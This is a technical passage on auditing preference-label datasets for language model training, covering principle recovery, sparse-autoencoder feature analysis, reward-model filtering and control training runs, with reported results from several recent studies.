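The votes on single principles are often more useful for an audit than the whole constitution. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out those that looked like biases, and tested them on about 13,000 human preferences. These came from AlpacaEval; Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots; and PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The table shows how often each principle matched the label when it applied and, in brackets, the share of pairs to which it applied.

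| Principle: choose the response that ... | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long and wordy | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| uses a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| puts staying neutral ahead of informing | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

A weak preference that applies to nearly every pair can affect training more than a strong one that seldom applies. In PRISM, the length principle applies to about 7,260 of the 7,490 pairs and is right on about 1,120 more pairs than it is wrong. The numbered-list principle is more accurate, so accuracy alone would make lists look like the main problem, but it applies to only about 1,330 pairs and is right on about 570 more than it is wrong.

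#### The 2025 improvement

Principles are proposed from one pair at a time, so many of them are too narrow. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found one that favoured engaging with a user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. No later step can repair such a principle, and it may be randomly sampled to represent its whole cluster.

They made two improved versions. The first prompts for more general principles and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster. The second also gives the proposing model three pairs together whose responses differ in similar ways. It finds these by representing each pair as the difference between its two responses in content, style and sentiment.

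| Test set | Original method | First version | Second version | Unrelated principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs made from five known principles | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap of at least 2 | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 47.0% |
| Human harmlessness labels | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

The improvement on UltraFeedback is 5 points, measured on 500 test pairs that Henneking and Beger selected for their clear differences. Neither version helped on the human harmlessness labels, where the differences are subtle. The differences between two rationales for the same answer are probably subtle too.

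The last column is a control in which the judge followed irrelevant principles, about matters such as cats and dogs. The recovered principles did better than these, but this does not show that they describe the labels. A vague principle such as "choose the more helpful response" would also beat the control, just by letting the judge use its own preferences.

In the set made from known principles, Henneking and Beger could compare the recovered list of principles with the true one. A language model rated their similarity at 5.0 out of 10 for the original method and 5.4 for the second version. But the model rated the true list's similarity to itself at only 5.8, so the ratings are too crude to show how much of the list each version recovered.

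### Describing the differences between responses

Inverse Constitutional AI can only find what a language model proposes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a statistical summary of how the responses differ, made before anyone looks at the labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features.

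An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the method subtracts one response's vector from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, with about four active for any one pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check the description, another model uses it to annotate 300 other pairs, and the method keeps the description only if the annotations correlate with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

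Only the last stage uses the labels. For each feature j, a regression estimates

P(A beats B) = σ( a + b_j · z_j + g · length difference )

where z_j shows how much more of the feature A has than B. The coefficient b_j measures how well the feature predicts the label once the model has allowed for length.

This procedure distinguishes features that the labels could reward, which differ within pairs, from features that they do reward, which also predict the winner. An audit can easily confuse the two. If both rationales in every pair cite the file equally well, no labeller can teach the model to cite it better. A developer can discover this before paying for any labels.

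Across seven datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. People had written reasons for some of the labels, and 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI.

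Some of the findings would be hard to guess. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other response provided harmful content. Inverse Constitutional AI did not find this. In another dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered the chance by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they were rejecting an irrelevant digression rather than sustainability itself. A model trained on these labels might learn to avoid the subject even when it matters.

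The method can reveal that labels reward headings or hedging, but it would probably miss whether they reward valid steps, which is a serious gap for rationales. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. A sound rationale and a copy that wrongly says 35% instead of 45% would have nearly the same embedding, so no feature is likely to capture the difference.

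*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a language model's own activations instead of to text embeddings. It finds the features that are active more often for chosen responses than for rejected ones, and trains a small reward model on them. It then discards new pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. This automates the filtering without requiring anyone to interpret the features. If the original labels favoured length, the filter could keep new pairs that favour it too.

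### How far to trust a recovered principle

A list of principles does not determine which one to follow when two conflict. Suppose an audit finds that a labeller prefers rationales that cite figures and also prefers short ones. If the longer rationale in a pair cites more figures, whoever applies the list has to decide which principle matters more.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Findeis also worked on this study. They tested six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In the other, it chose a response under each principle separately, and the majority of those choices decided the result.

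The two procedures agreed on only 73% of the test pairs. The model that read the whole list matched 64.5% of the original labels, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Some of the model's matches must therefore come from its own way of weighing the principles, which does not appear in the list. The majority vote matched 69.5% of the labels in the training data, so nearly 9 points of its accuracy there did not carry over to new pairs.

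Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a principle's meaning depends partly on the model applying it. But a single model agreed with its own earlier votes only 80.5% of the time, so more than two thirds of the disagreement between models would be expected from rerunning the same model.

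A refinement called ICAI+ drops weak candidates early and rewrites borderline ones based on where they succeed and fail. With it, agreement between the two procedures rose to 78%, and the majority vote nearly caught up with the other procedure, at 64.6% against 65.5%. This is useful for auditing, because anyone can check how a majority vote produced its result. The agreement between models hardly changed.

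Clifford and colleagues suggest using this instability to identify pairs that a person should review. If a pair's reconstructed label changes with the model or the procedure, the principles do not determine its label.

#### Prediction and cause

Even a principle that everyone applies in the same way may not be the reason for the labels. Suppose a labeller always picks the longer of two loan rationales, and the longer one cites more figures from the file in 850 of 1,000 pairs and fewer in the other 150. The principle "choose the rationale that cites more figures" then reproduces 85% of the labels. An auditor might reasonably consider that a good match, even though the number of figures did not influence any of the labeller's choices.

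The rule "choose the longer rationale" would reproduce all the labels, but it can be found only if the proposing model generates it. If it were generated, the 150 pairs on which the two rules disagree would show that it fits better, since the rule about figures gets all of them wrong. A high overall score is therefore less informative than comparing rival principles on the pairs where they disagree. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and they make no causal claims.

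The proposing model may also share the labeller's blind spots. If a judge misses skipped steps when a rationale sounds confident, a related model that reads the judge's choices may miss them too and attribute those choices to the winner's clarity. Even if someone else adds the principle "choose the rationale that skips steps", the same model might vote that it does not apply, because it detects no skipped steps. The audit would then report that the labeller favours clarity. A model from another developer reduces this risk only if it detects what the first one missed. The sparse autoencoder still needs a model to name its features, though not to propose them.

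The objection limits what these methods can prove, but they are still a good way to find out what the labels might reward. If the labeller is available, an auditor can test a recovered principle directly. For example, the auditor can add figures to the losing rationale without making it longer, then run the labeller again. If the label changes, that is direct evidence that the figures influenced it.

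If the labeller is no longer available, the auditor can still find out whether a pattern affects training. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature did not cause people's choices. They took the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of them, and trained reward models on the relabelled data. Accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and other abilities did not suffer. This shows that the original labels were making the reward model less safe, though it does not establish why the users voted as they did.

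### Auditing whole datasets

Public datasets contain too many pairs for people to check, so auditors have started to run models over all of them. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score both responses in every pair from five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs.

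This does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose it is right about 85% of pairs and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the two will agree on

0.85 · (1 − e) + 0.15 · e

of the pairs. Agreement of 75% then implies that e is about 14%. But if the labels and the reward model both favour long responses, they will agree on many wrong labels, and the true share will be higher.

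Djuhera and colleagues also found that score differences in HelpSteer cluster around zero, which suggests that many of its pairs contain responses of similar quality. In some pairs from the coding dataset, both programs do the same thing and the chosen one just includes more commentary. A model trained on these pairs could learn to explain its code, or only to write more text around it.

They then built a dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs that passed filters for prompt quality and for agreement with the reward model. UltraMix has 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, and it raised a Llama model's average benchmark score from 53.96 to 54.16. Adding 20,000 pairs, chosen mainly to strengthen mathematics, coding and instruction following, raised the score to 56.04. A developer can therefore drop many pairs without lowering the average score, but most of the improvement came from changing the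 mix of tasks.

#### A verdict on every pair

A single reward score does not show how the two responses in a pair differ. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had three language models annotate 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs, using three different prompts each. For every pair, the models named the main difference (safety, factuality, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style), rated its size from 0 to 1, and rated their confidence that the label was correct. The prompts included an instruction not to count length as a merit.

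An auditor of rationales could use such annotations to find every pair that differs mainly in reasoning but has a doubtful label. However, the annotating models are given the winning response, so they might defer to the existing label, like the people who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

He and colleagues used the annotations to give each pair its own β in the DPO loss:

β = 0.03 + 0.27 · size · confidence

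A pair with a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 gets a β of 0.22, while a pair with a doubtful difference in style, with a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5, gets a β of 0.06. A larger β makes the first updates stronger, but the loss levels off sooner. The control models were trained with a random β for each pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Random β | β from the annotations | One tuned β for all pairs |
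|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.35% | 41.02% | 41.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.80% |

The annotations beat random values for all three models, so they seem to contain some information about the pairs. They did not beat ordinary DPO. The random values had their own average and spread, and either might explain part of the annotations' advantage over them. Shuffling the annotated values among the pairs would be a tighter control because it would keep both the same.

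#### Plain mistakes

Some faults in the labels come from processing errors rather than anyone's preferences. Suppose a script that reads a judge's written verdicts mistakes a score of 1 for a score of 10. The worst responses are then labelled as chosen, and their pairs appear to have the clearest margins in the dataset. A filter that keeps only large gaps would tend to keep these pairs. An auditor can find them by sorting the pairs by score and reading the extremes, or by checking whether the judge's written comments match its scores. Strong disagreement with an independent reward model is another warning sign.

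#### Checking that two criteria differ

Developers who collect separate labels for two qualities should check that the labels measure different things. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, checked this in 3,888 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with simulated tools. Under the standard prompt, judging helpfulness in effect meant judging whether the agent had completed the task safely, so Plaut removed every reference to safety. The helpfulness and safety scores in the DPO data were then almost uncorrelated, with an R² of 0.01, meaning that one score accounted for 1% of the variation in the other.

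The same check would work for a dataset with separate scores for, say, logical support and plausibility. If one score predicts the other almost perfectly, both probably reflect a single overall judgment of the rationale.

Two qualities with a low correlation in the data can still become correlated through training. Among Plaut's trained models, the safer ones tended to be less helpful (R² = 0.77). Even training on both scores together did not produce models that did well on both, although the data included examples of agents that did. An auditor therefore needs to measure both qualities again after training.

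### Control training runs

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a set of labels is to train on those labels and on altered copies of them. Everything else has to stay the same, including the pairs, the starting model and β. Each version needs several runs because results vary from run to run, as they did in the AIMS study.

In the first control, a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as chosen. About half the labels stay as they were, so training rewards any feature about as much as it penalises it. If the model still improves, something other than the labels is the reason. It may have benefited from the texts themselves, particularly if a stronger model wrote them and the loss includes a term that raises the probability of chosen responses.

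The second control marks the longer response as chosen in every pair. Suppose experts judge 60% of a model's rationales sound before training, 61% after training on shuffled labels, 67% after training on length-only labels and 69% after training on the real ones. Length-only labels then produce most of the improvement that the real labels do. This does not prove that the labeller relied on length, since sound rationales may often be longer, in which case length-only labels would tend to favour sound rationales too.

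A length-balanced training run can help separate the effect of length from whatever else the labels reward. If the longer rationale wins 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, the developer keeps all 3,000 pairs that the shorter rationale won and a random 3,000 of the other 7,000. Length no longer predicts the label in these 6,000 pairs. If training on them works about as well as training on 6,000 random pairs from the full set, the labels must contain something useful besides length.

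The third control has a second labeller mark the same pairs. Both labellers then score both trained models and the starting model. A gain that appears only in the first labeller's scores probably reflects that labeller's quirks. Plaut included a version of this check in the main experiment. GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B each labelled the data, and each scored only the models trained on the other's labels. Training on safety labels still raised the safety scores substantially, so the models had not merely learned one labeller's preferences.

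However, the two evaluators followed the same written instructions, so a fault in the instructions would affect both. They could also share a limitation that changing the labeller would not reveal. For example, two judges that read only the text would both choose the debt rationale over the postcode one, and a model trained on either judge's labels would score well with the other.
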